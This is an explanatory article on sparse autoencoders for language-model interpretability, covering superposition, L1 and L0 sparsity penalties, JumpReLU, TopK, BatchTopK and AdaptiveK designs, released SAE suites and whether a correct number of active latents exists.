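# Choosing the sparsity level and extracting successive features in sparse autoencoders

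## What a sparse autoencoder computes and why it needs a sparsity setting

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger neural network as a sum of a few directions. It takes those directions from a long list, called the dictionary, which it learns from many examples of that state. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, use SAEs mostly on language models. They hope that each direction in the dictionary stands for one recognisable concept, so that a person can see which concepts the model represents at a given word. Whoever trains an SAE has to choose how few directions each sum should use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *Sparse but Wrong* that every training method involves this choice, whether the trainer sets the number directly or influences it through a coefficient.

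### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. We can treat the activation as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. The main activation has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

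Interpreting such a vector one entry, or neuron, at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The linear representation hypothesis offers a different unit, the direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, divide it into two claims: that an activation decomposes into features a person could understand independently, and that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If feature $j$ has direction $w_j$ and is present with strength $f_j$, the activation is roughly

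$$x \approx \sum_j f_j\, w_j .$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of vectors for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The hypothesis is still unproven, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) collects results that fit it badly, including concepts such as the days of the week, which seem to need several dimensions each. A standard SAE is built on the hypothesis, so where the hypothesis is wrong, there may be no single direction for the SAE to find.

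An $m$-dimensional space has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than $m$ features in that space, some of their directions can't be perpendicular, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. They produced it by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so larger spaces can represent many more features than they have dimensions with little overlap.

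When feature directions overlap, reading along one also picks up some of the others, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features share one dimension. The first adds 1 to the activation and the second subtracts 1. If only one is on, the sign shows which. If both are on, they cancel, and the activation is 0, just as it is when neither is on. Suppose each is on independently with probability $p$. A decoder that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability $p^2$. It accounts for a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 95% when $p$ is 0.05 and 99% when $p$ is 0.01. The best linear readout accounts for only 50%, however rare the features are. So superposition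 works when features are rare, but recovering the features takes a nonlinear step.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE attempts to undo superposition without knowing the features in advance. It takes in an activation $x$ with $m$ entries, computes $n$ hidden values from it (usually with $n$ much larger than $m$), and rebuilds the activation from those values:

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

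$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, d_i$$

The top line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed offset from the input, then, for each hidden unit, takes a weighted sum of the entries, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The line below is the decoder, which multiplies each hidden value $a_i$ by a direction $d_i$ (column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds up the results. These columns are the dictionary, and $n$ is the width of the SAE.

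Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call a hidden unit a latent and reserve "feature" for the concept it may or may not capture. Older papers, including Bricken and colleagues', use "feature" for both. The distinction is worth keeping because it is unclear whether latents match features.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(a)$$

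The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the activation. The sparsity term $S(a)$ grows as the code $a$ becomes less sparse, and the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. Some designs drop this term and limit the number of active latents through $\sigma$ instead. Many also add a term to revive latents that have stopped activating. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the SAE trains on a large corpus of activations while the language model stays frozen.

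Two common measures of sparsity are L0, the number of non-zero latents averaged over inputs, and L1, the sum of the latents' absolute values. People usually mean L0 when they talk about sparsity, but L0 changes in jumps, so gradient descent, which needs a slope to follow, can't minimize it directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put L1 in the loss. They also hold every dictionary direction at a fixed length. Otherwise, training could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by doubling the length of each direction and halving each latent's value.

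For fit, the usual measures are the mean squared error and the variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always answering with the average. Fit in this sense concerns the activation, which anyone can measure. It's a different quantity from the share of a *feature's* variance in the two-feature example, which only someone who already knows the features can compute.

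The last quantity is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

### Why fit alone cannot choose

A wide SAE can reconstruct its inputs perfectly without learning anything beyond the original neurons. For example, if the activations have 512 entries and the SAE has 1,024 latents, each entry can have one latent that copies it when it is positive and another that copies its size when it is negative. The reconstruction is exact, so the squared error does not penalize this solution, even though around 512 latents are active on every input and the dictionary only lists each original neuron twice, with opposite signs.

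One might hope that a better dictionary would settle the matter. It doesn't, because even with the right dictionary the code for a single activation remains open. Take two dimensions and three directions of length 1:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$$

The dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more directions than the space has dimensions. The first two directions are perpendicular, and $d_3$ has cosine similarity 0.6 with $d_1$ and 0.8 with $d_2$. We decompose the activation $x = (3, 4)$, leaving out the biases.

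| Decomposition | Squared error | L0 | L1 | Sum of squared coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3d_1 + 4d_2$ | 0 | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| $5d_3$ | 0 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| $1.5d_1 + 2d_2 + 2.5d_3$ | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12.5 |

All three are exact, and so is every mixture of the form $(3 - 0.6t)\,d_1 + (4 - 0.8t)\,d_2 + t\,d_3$ for any $t$ between 0 and 5. The squared error is zero for all of these mixtures, so choosing one requires a further preference. Minimising L1 gives $5d_3$, with a single active latent, while minimising the sum of squared coefficients gives the bottom row, with all three active. Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997), in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, compared the two rules using three axes in a plane and then using 64 samples of recorded speech, represented with 128 basis vectors. The sum-of-squares rule produced many more sizeable coefficients than the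 L1 rule did.

If the dictionary contained only $d_1$ and $d_2$, there would have been no tie, because each point in the plane can be written in exactly one way as a combination of two perpendicular directions. The extra directions create the need for a sparsity setting.

The same example shows what $\lambda$ does. If only $d_3$ is active, with value $a$, the loss is $(5 - a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 5 - \lambda/2$. At $\lambda = 1$ the latent is 4.5, so the L1 penalty breaks the tie but also makes the reconstruction slightly worse. At $\lambda = 10$ the latent is zero, and none of the activation is reconstructed. A value of $\lambda$ means little by itself because its effect depends on the scale of the data. If every activation doubles, the squared error quadruples while the L1 penalty only doubles, so the same $\lambda$ gives the penalty half as much relative weight. Cunningham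 and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.00086 for a dictionary twice as wide as the activation, but you can infer almost nothing from this about how sparse an SAE on another model would be at that value.

The sparsest reconstruction may be wrong. If $(3, 4)$ arose from two features along $d_1$ and $d_2$ that happened to occur together, the sparsest reconstruction uses a feature that wasn't present. Elhage and colleagues note that when features are less sparse than the arrangement of directions allows for, several present features can add up to an activation with more than one plausible reconstruction. Sometimes the activation retains no information about which features were present. Shi and colleagues place three directions in a plane at 120° to each other. One active feature at a time is perfectly recoverable, but all three at equal strength sum to zero, which no method can distinguish from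 an input with no active features. Preferring sparse codes is an assumption about the data, and Lewicki and Sejnowski treat it as one by writing the L1 penalty as a prior probability on the coefficients.

Finding the sparsest code is also hard. An encoder that only took dot products with the three directions would return 3, 4 and 5 for our activation. The decoder would then rebuild $(6, 8)$, twice the activation, because the overlapping directions count the same content again. Exact search is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. An SAE's encoder instead uses only one matrix multiplication and one nonlinearity. Bricken and colleagues chose it over stronger iterative methods partly because it could handle the 8 billion activations they trained on. They were also concerned that a stronger method might recover features that the language model, itself made of simple layers,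 cannot access.

### The origin in sparse coding

The loss is much older than language models. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular positions and angles. They modelled small patches of natural photographs as sums of basis functions (the counterpart of dictionary directions) and minimised squared error plus $\lambda$ times a cost on the coefficients. The learned basis functions were localised and oriented, much like the edges the cells respond to. A companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), reports that all the cost functions they tried, including the absolute value (the L1 penalty), gave qualitatively similar results.

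Olshausen and Field intended the basis functions to overlap, and the sparseness penalty determines which of several overlapping functions describes a given piece of structure. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) adds that only the functions needed for a given image then become active, which makes the code a nonlinear function of the image. The main difference from an SAE is that Olshausen and Field found the coefficients by running a separate minimisation for every image patch, whereas an SAE computes them in a single pass through its encoder.

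They set $\lambda$ by hand, at 0.14 times the standard deviation of the images.

### How sparse, and what "successive" can mean

Nearly three decades later, choosing the setting was still largely a matter of judgement. In their review *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that a larger coefficient makes the code sparser and easier to interpret but loses more information. This tradeoff doesn't determine which value to use. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric that would show whether an SAE was working, but reported that they had found nothing satisfactory. In synthetic data, the experimenter plants the features and knows how many are active on average (the true L0), so the SAE's L0 can be compared with it. Nobody knows the true L0 for a real language model, and it isn't obvious that one exists. Whether there is a right sparsity level and how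 anyone would recognise it are therefore open questions.

A separate question is whether features can be extracted one after another and, if so, whether they can stay perpendicular without harming the fit. The model for this is principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions, ordered by how much variance each captures. Olshausen and Field contrasted their method with PCA because its components looked nothing like cells in the visual cortex. But PCA does provide an order and exact orthogonality, both of which a standard SAE lacks. Gradient descent adjusts all the latents together, the encoder computes them all in one pass, and Cunningham and colleagues call the numbering of their dictionary arbitrary.

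Extracting features successively can mean either of two procedures, and each can be used without the other. The first is to learn the dictionary in stages, by learning some directions, subtracting what they explain, and learning the next ones from the residual, the part left over. The second is to encode one input in steps with a dictionary that is already complete, by choosing the latent that best matches the activation, subtracting its contribution, and choosing again. Costa and colleagues build an SAE whose encoder works in the second way, using an older algorithm called matching pursuit.

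A dictionary with more directions than the activation has dimensions can't be orthogonal, however it is learned. The unavoidable overlap can be small. By a bound that Shi and colleagues review, among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions (the sizes in Bricken and colleagues' main SAE), some pair must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.04 in absolute value. The few latents active on a single input could still all be perpendicular to each other. In the example above, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are perpendicular and reconstruct $(3, 4)$ exactly, but this takes two active latents, while $d_3$ does it alone.

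## How the number of active latents is set

Someone training an SAE can either penalize active latents or fix their number, L0, directly. With a penalty, they choose the sparsity coefficient λ and learn the L0 only after training. Fixing L0 removes the need for λ. The first SAEs for language models used a penalty. The large releases of 2025 and 2026 fix L0 or steer training towards a target, partly because of a side effect of the L1 penalty.

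### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

In the previous section's example, the L1 penalty lowered a lone latent from 5 to $5 - \lambda/2$. For any latent that is active alone, let $p = d \cdot x$ be the projection of the activation on the latent's direction $d$ (of length 1), meaning how far the activation extends in that direction. Without the biases, the loss is $\|x\|^2 - p^2 + (p - a)^2 + \lambda a$. Since $a$ can't be negative, the best value is

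$$a = \max\left(0,\; p - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $p = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$, the latent takes the value 2, although the activation extends 3 units along $d$. The correct value of 3 would give a loss of 6, all of it penalty, while 2 gives a loss of 5, made up of a squared error of 1 and a penalty of 4. This underestimate is called shrinkage. Weak latents lose a larger fraction of their value because the penalty subtracts the same $\lambda/2$ from each one. At $\lambda = 2$, a projection of 1.5 loses two thirds of its size and a projection of 30 loses one thirtieth.

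λ sets both the cutoff below which a latent goes to zero and how much the remaining latents shrink, so raising λ to get a sparser code also increases shrinkage. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) measured this with a score that equals 1 when reconstructions have the right length on average and falls below 1 when they are too short. On a one-layer language model, SAEs with an L1 penalty scored below 1, and the score fell further as λ rose. Scaling the latents back up after training doesn't fully fix this, because the SAE also learned its encoder and decoder directions under the penalty, and these may be worse as a result.

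### Penalising the count instead

An L0 penalty charges λ for each active latent, whatever its size. If our latent is off, the loss is $\|x\|^2$. If it is on, the charge doesn't depend on $a$, so the best value is simply $a = p$, and the loss is $\|x\|^2 - p^2 + \lambda$. Comparing the two gives a rule for positive projections:

$$\text{keep the latent if } p^2 > \lambda, \text{ and then set } a = p .$$

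With $p = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$, the latent stays on because $p^2 = 9$ exceeds $\lambda$, and its value is 3, with no shrinkage.

The same $\lambda$ gives different cutoffs under the two penalties. At $\lambda = 2$, the cutoff is a projection of 1 under the L1 penalty and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, under the L0 penalty. A latent with a projection of 1.2 therefore stays active under the L1 penalty, with a value of 0.2, but is set to zero under the L0 penalty.

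Both rules assume a single active latent, but they also hold when the active directions are perpendicular. When directions overlap, other latents can partly replace one that is removed. The best code under an L0 penalty then includes a latent only if removing it and readjusting the others would raise the squared error by more than λ.

### Why λ does not carry over from layer to layer

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the data. If one layer's activations are ten times as long as another's, its cutoff must also be ten times as large to have the same effect. This requires a λ 10 times as large under the L1 penalty, where the cutoff is $\lambda/2$, and 100 times as large under the L0 penalty, where the cutoff is $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

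Differences of this size are common. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report in *Gemma Scope 2* that the length of raw activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and between places within a layer. They divide all activations from one place by a single number so that the mean squared length is 1, and undo the scaling after training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rescale each input separately to length 1 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, which also removes differences in length between tokens.

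Rescaling makes it easier to reuse λ across layers, but the same value may still not suit every layer. For example, two layers might both have activations of length 1. If each activation in the first layer is an equal sum of 10 perpendicular features, each squared projection is 0.1. If each activation in the second is an equal sum of 100, each squared projection is 0.01. An L0 penalty with $\lambda = 0.05$ then keeps all ten features in the first layer and none in the second.

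The coefficients people use in practice vary accordingly. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) trained the ordinary ReLU SAE baselines in *AdaptiveK* with L1 coefficients from 0.6 to 4 on the small Pythia models and from 0.012 to 0.06 on larger models such as Gemma and Llama. The coefficients for the small models were at least ten times larger, even though the architecture and type of penalty were the same.

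### Gated SAEs and JumpReLU

An L0 penalty gives the right magnitudes, but gradient descent can't minimise a count directly. Researchers found several ways round this in 2024. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues kept the L1 penalty and moved it to a place where shrinkage does less harm. The encoder of their Gated SAE has one path that decides which latents are on and another that sets their size:

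$$g = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}, \qquad a = \mathbf{1}[g > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[g>0]$ is 1 where the gate value is positive and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This on-off switch is flat on both sides of its jump, so no gradient passes through it to the gate. The training loss therefore has a third term:

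$$\|x - \hat{x}(a)\|^2 + \lambda \|\text{ReLU}(g)\|_1 + \|x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(g))\|^2$$

The penalty applies to the positive gate values, and the last term trains those same values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. Without that term, the penalty would push the gate values down and nothing would directly train them to detect the right latents. The gate values still shrink, but the final reconstruction uses them only to determine which latents are active. The magnitudes have their own scale and bias, which the penalty doesn't apply to.

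On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs showed almost no shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. The ordinary SAEs had 50% more latents in this comparison, to offset the compute that the third term adds to Gated SAE training. In a small blind study, raters found the latents of both about equally interpretable. However, the practitioner still has to choose λ and train several SAEs to get close to a desired L0.

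To save parameters, the two paths of a Gated SAE can share their directions and differ only in scale and bias. The encoder then reduces to one linear layer followed by JumpReLU, a function that returns its input $z$ unchanged if $z$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and zero otherwise. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) built SAEs on JumpReLU directly and reported the best reconstruction at a given sparsity among the recent designs they compared on Gemma 2 9B. Each latent has its own learned threshold, and the loss penalizes L0 directly.

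How can a threshold learn from a count? On a single input, nudging $\theta$ usually changes nothing. Averaged over many inputs, the loss does change smoothly. Suppose again that the latent acts alone and that its encoder computes the projection exactly, so $z = p$. Raising $\theta$ slightly turns the latent off for inputs whose projection was just above $\theta$. Each of these inputs adds about $\theta^2$ to the squared error and saves λ in penalty. If $\rho(\theta)$ is the density of inputs at the threshold, the slope of the average loss is

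$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \rho(\theta)\,(\theta^2 - \lambda).$$

The slope is zero at $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$, which is the cutoff we found above. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\theta = 1$, the slope is negative, so gradient descent raises the threshold.

The density is unknown, but we can estimate it by counting the inputs that fall in a narrow window around $\theta$. Only these inputs contribute to the threshold's gradient during training. This substitute for the missing derivative is called a pseudo-gradient or straight-through estimator. We must also choose the window's width, called the bandwidth. A wide window includes more inputs but blurs the estimate, and a narrow one makes it noisy. McDougall and colleagues use 0.001 in all their runs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's JumpReLU SAEs follow a 2025 variant by Conerly and colleagues, in which gradients also flow through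 the threshold to the rest of the SAE's weights.

Another option is to replace the count with a smooth curve that resembles it, such as $\lambda \sum_i \tanh(c\,a_i)$. The tanh function is 0 at 0 and levels off at 1. With $c = 4$, a latent at 0.1 adds $0.38\lambda$ to the loss, and a latent at 3 adds almost exactly $\lambda$. Because the curve is practically flat at 3, the penalty doesn't shrink strong latents, but it acts much like an L1 penalty on latents close to zero. The practitioner has to set both $c$ and $\lambda$, which depend on the scale of the activations.

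### Aiming at a target

With any of these penalties, L0 is still an outcome of training. McDougall and colleagues made it an input by replacing the linear L0 penalty with a quadratic one around a target $L_0^\star$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\|a\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

Here $\|a\|_0$ is the number of active latents. The penalty raises the thresholds when this count is above the target and lowers them when it is below. λ now sets how strongly the penalty moves the count towards the target. McDougall and colleagues say that the factor $2/L_0^\star$ makes the penalty's slope about the same as the linear penalty's when the count is twice the target. The formula as printed gives a slope of $4\lambda$ there instead of $\lambda$, so the match is loose.

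If the quadratic penalty applies to each input separately, as the formula is written, it pushes the average L0 towards the target and also discourages L0 from varying between inputs. This is because the average squared deviation from the target equals the squared deviation of the average plus the variance. The penalty therefore works somewhat against one advantage of JumpReLU, which is that inputs with more content can use more latents.

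A few latents can also be active almost all the time without this being visible in the average. McDougall and colleagues therefore added a second penalty on latents that fire often. A strong version eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK has no sparsity penalty, so the loss is the squared error alone. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the $k$ largest and sets the rest to zero. The idea comes from Makhzani and Frey in 2013, and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models. The practitioner sets L0 directly by choosing $k$, which also makes comparisons easier. To compare other designs at an exact L0, Gao and colleagues had to interpolate between SAEs with L0 values above and below it.

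A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty to pull its $k$ active latents towards zero. With 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than an L1-penalised ReLU SAE at equal L0, and about as well as a Gated SAE. Gao and colleagues then trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations, and varied $k$ from 32 to 512 in their scaling experiments.

A fixed $k$ has its own drawback, since allowing more latents than an activation needs can worsen the reconstruction. In the previous section's example, the activation was $(3, 4)$, and its plain dot products with the three directions were 3, 4 and 5. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps the 5, and $5d_3$ reconstructs the activation exactly. With $k = 2$ it keeps the 5 and the 4, and $5d_3 + 4d_2$ gives $(3, 8)$, a squared error of 16. A trained encoder can learn weights that reduce this double counting, but it still has to use a second latent for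 an activation that needs only one.

A TopK SAE can have fewer than $k$ active latents, because a ReLU is usually applied alongside the TopK step and removes negative values. Gao and colleagues found that the $k$ largest values were almost always positive at reasonable settings, so the ReLU made no visible difference to training. Yao and colleagues found that their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M had exactly $k$ active latents for $k$ between 20 and 320, but often had fewer at $k = 640$.

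BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda proposed in 2024, relaxes the fixed allowance by sharing it across a batch. For $N$ inputs, it keeps the $N \times k$ largest values in the whole batch. Take two inputs and $k = 2$:

| | Encoder values | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 9, 8, 7, 1 | 9, 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Input B | 3, 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 3, 1 | 3 |

Both methods keep four values in total, but BatchTopK gives input A three latents and input B one. The average is still $k$.

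After training, a shared budget would make an input's code depend on the other inputs in its batch, so a fixed global threshold replaces it. In the table, any threshold from 1 up to just below 3 keeps the same four values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that a BatchTopK SAE is then equivalent to a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents instead of one for each. Training still produces different results. In their experiments, the BatchTopK SAEs relied much more on the encoder bias than the JumpReLU SAEs did, and their bias values varied far more widely.

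The scale of the activations also matters in BatchTopK, even though it has no λ. BatchTopK compares encoder values across inputs, so (biases aside) an activation with twice the norm has values twice as large and gets a larger share of the active latents. This is desirable if activations with larger norms contain more features, but not if their features are just stronger.

### AdaptiveK: predicting a budget for each input

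Yao, Zhang and Du vary the number of active latents with the complexity of the text. They had GPT-4.1-mini score passages from 0 to 10 on six dimensions, including vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts. They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, to predict the score from the activation of each passage's last token. On Pythia-70M, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.72, and two more flexible predictors did about as well (0.74 and 0.71). A linear probe therefore seems to recover this kind of complexity reasonably well.

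The predicted score $c$ sets the number of latents through an S-shaped curve:

$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + \exp\left[-s\left(\frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} - 0.5\right)\right]}$$

The SAE keeps the $k$ largest values, as in TopK. Yao and colleagues set $k_{\min} = 20$ and $k_{\max} = 320$. They print the steepness $s$ as 0.6 in one place and 6.0 in others, but their worked examples show that 6 is correct. For example, they report 95 latents for a passage with a predicted score of 3.18, and the formula gives 95 with $s = 6$ but 162 with $s = 0.6$. At $s = 6$, a score of 0 gives about 34 latents, a score of 5 gives 170, and a score of 10 gives about 306.

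AdaptiveK trains in three phases. First the probe trains alone, then the SAE trains with the probe frozen, and finally the two train together with a penalty that keeps the probe close to where it started. AdaptiveK still partly relies on the older method, since the SAE's loss includes a small L1 term divided by the length of the activation.

In the main tests, on eight language models with 16,384 latents per SAE, AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction error than seven other designs at equal sparsity. There are reasons for caution about how much of this comes from the adaptive budget:

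- Each SAE saw only 250,000 activations, one from the end of each passage. Yao and colleagues put the usual benchmark training set at 500 million tokens, 2,000 times as many. The baselines mostly trained on the same small set, so a gap could reflect how quickly each design learns and might close with more data.
- JumpReLU was not among the seven, although it also lets the number of active latents vary with the input and needs no complexity score to do so.
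- The shape of the curve had little effect on fit. On Gemma-2-2B, an exponential curve used an average of 144 latents and explained 78% of the variance. The S-shaped curve used 214 and explained 80%.

The complexity of a passage may also not be the right quantity to use. The number of latents an SAE needs depends on how many features are present in each activation, and a difficult passage contains plenty of easy tokens. When Yao and colleagues applied AdaptiveK at different positions in a passage on Gemma-2-9B, the average budget rose only slightly, from 267 latents at position 10 to 282 at position 100 and 290 at position 1,000. This is consistent with the probe mostly measuring the passage, but averages at fixed positions can't show whether the budget varies much between individual tokens.

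Yao and colleagues present AdaptiveK as a way to avoid extensive tuning, since one training run covers a range of sparsity levels. But someone still has to choose the range, and the range largely determines the average. On Gemma-2-2B, with the minimum fixed at 20:

| Maximum $k$ | Average $k$ in use | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 480 | 313 | 0.768 |
| 640 | 415 | 0.789 |

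In AdaptiveK, doubling the maximum number of active latents nearly doubled the average, and the fit improved as it does with a larger $k$ in an ordinary TopK SAE. Raising the steepness from 2 to 12 had less effect, increasing the average from 188 to 232. AdaptiveK therefore distributes active latents among inputs, but the practitioner still decides how many to use overall.

### Settings in released suites

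Training SAEs for every layer of a language model is expensive, so many researchers download suites published by large laboratories and inherit the suites' sparsity settings. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind (2024) said the suite has more than 400 SAEs and explained that the original SAE design made it hard to detect which features were present while also estimating their strength.

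Three later suites moved away from the designs of early 2024. None uses a plain L1 penalty or a Gated encoder, which now serve mainly as baselines. McDougall and colleagues covered the Gemma 3 models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covered seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. McDougall and colleagues call JumpReLU only a slight improvement over the alternatives, and they say they are less excited about research into new architectures than about using SAEs for real tasks.

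| Suite | Method | L0 or λ | What its makers say about the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | JumpReLU | Average L0 of 71 in the SAE used for the public demonstration | The file name records 71 as an average |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | JumpReLU with quadratic penalty | Target L0 of 10 or 100 at every layer; 10, 50 or 150 at four selected layers | "Medium" values suit most tasks |
| Qwen-Scope, 2026 | TopK | $k$ = 50 or 100 | No reason in the account of training |
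| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, 2026 | JumpReLU with target | L0 of 80 or 160; λ = 1.0 | No reason |

The figure for Gemma Scope comes from Google's *gemma scope* model card and belongs to one SAE, at layer 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model.

Gemma Scope 2 comes closest to offering guidance. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* model card sorts the SAEs into "small" (an L0 of 10 to 20), "medium" (30 to 60) and "large" (60 to 150), and recommends "medium" while adding that the best choice may depend on the use. The recommendation is about usefulness, and the card gives no measurement to support the boundaries. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* starts the top band at 90 instead of 60, so an SAE with an L0 of 70 is "large" according to the card but has no label according to the announcement. The card refers users to the configuration file saved with each SAE for its exact L0.

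He and colleagues justify using JumpReLU by its record in Gemma Scope, but they don't explain why they chose L0 values of 80 and 160. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, where they tried both, doubling L0 had only a limited effect on the variance explained, but it generally improved the language model's predictions when they substituted the reconstruction for the original activation. How much the additional 80 latents help therefore depends on which of these two reasonable measures of fit is used.

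*Qwen-Scope* uses $k = 50$ and $k = 100$ at every layer of its five dense models (those that use all their weights on each token), though the activation has 2,048 entries in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest. In its two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights on each token, the SAEs with $k = 50$ always have 32,000 latents and those with $k = 100$ always have 128,000. A user who compares the two SAEs at a given layer of those models can't tell whether a difference comes from $k$ or the number of latents, because both change.

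## Whether there is a correct number of active latents

Papers that propose a new SAE design usually include a graph of fit against L0 for SAEs trained at several values of L0. Fit improves as more latents become active, and the design with the better fit at each L0 looks like the better design. On this view, researchers are free to choose L0, since no value is wrong.

This assumes that lowering L0 only makes the SAE leave more out, while the directions in its dictionary stay about the same. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue in a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper that the directions change too. When L0 is too low, each latent's direction contains parts of several features, an effect known as feature mixing. They conclude that there is a correct L0 and that an SAE trained at another value learns wrong features.

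### Synthetic data with a known answer

Their smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered L0 to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because it fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch. They started this SAE from the correct dictionary, so any error had to come from training. Training moved it away from that dictionary, giving the latents for features 1 to 4 each a positive component of feature 0 but no components of one another. When they reversed the correlation to −0.4, the component of feature 0 became negative. The mixing grew as the correlation got stronger and as L0 fell further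 below 2. Below 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

Negative mixing could be a particular nuisance in language models because many concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for "French poetry" that contains a small negative component of "Harry Potter".

A larger experiment uses 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between the features. The most frequent feature is active on 34.5% of inputs and the least frequent on 5%, and the true L0 is 11.

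| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and those for frequent features are the worst |
| 11 | All 50 features, correctly |
| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are correct |

A sparsity–fit curve can rank a trained SAE above one with the correct directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE by hand from the 50 correct directions, limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared it with the trained SAE on 100,000 samples. The hand-built SAE had a squared error of 4.88, and the trained one had 2.73. The trained SAE also had the lower error at the other L0 values below 11.

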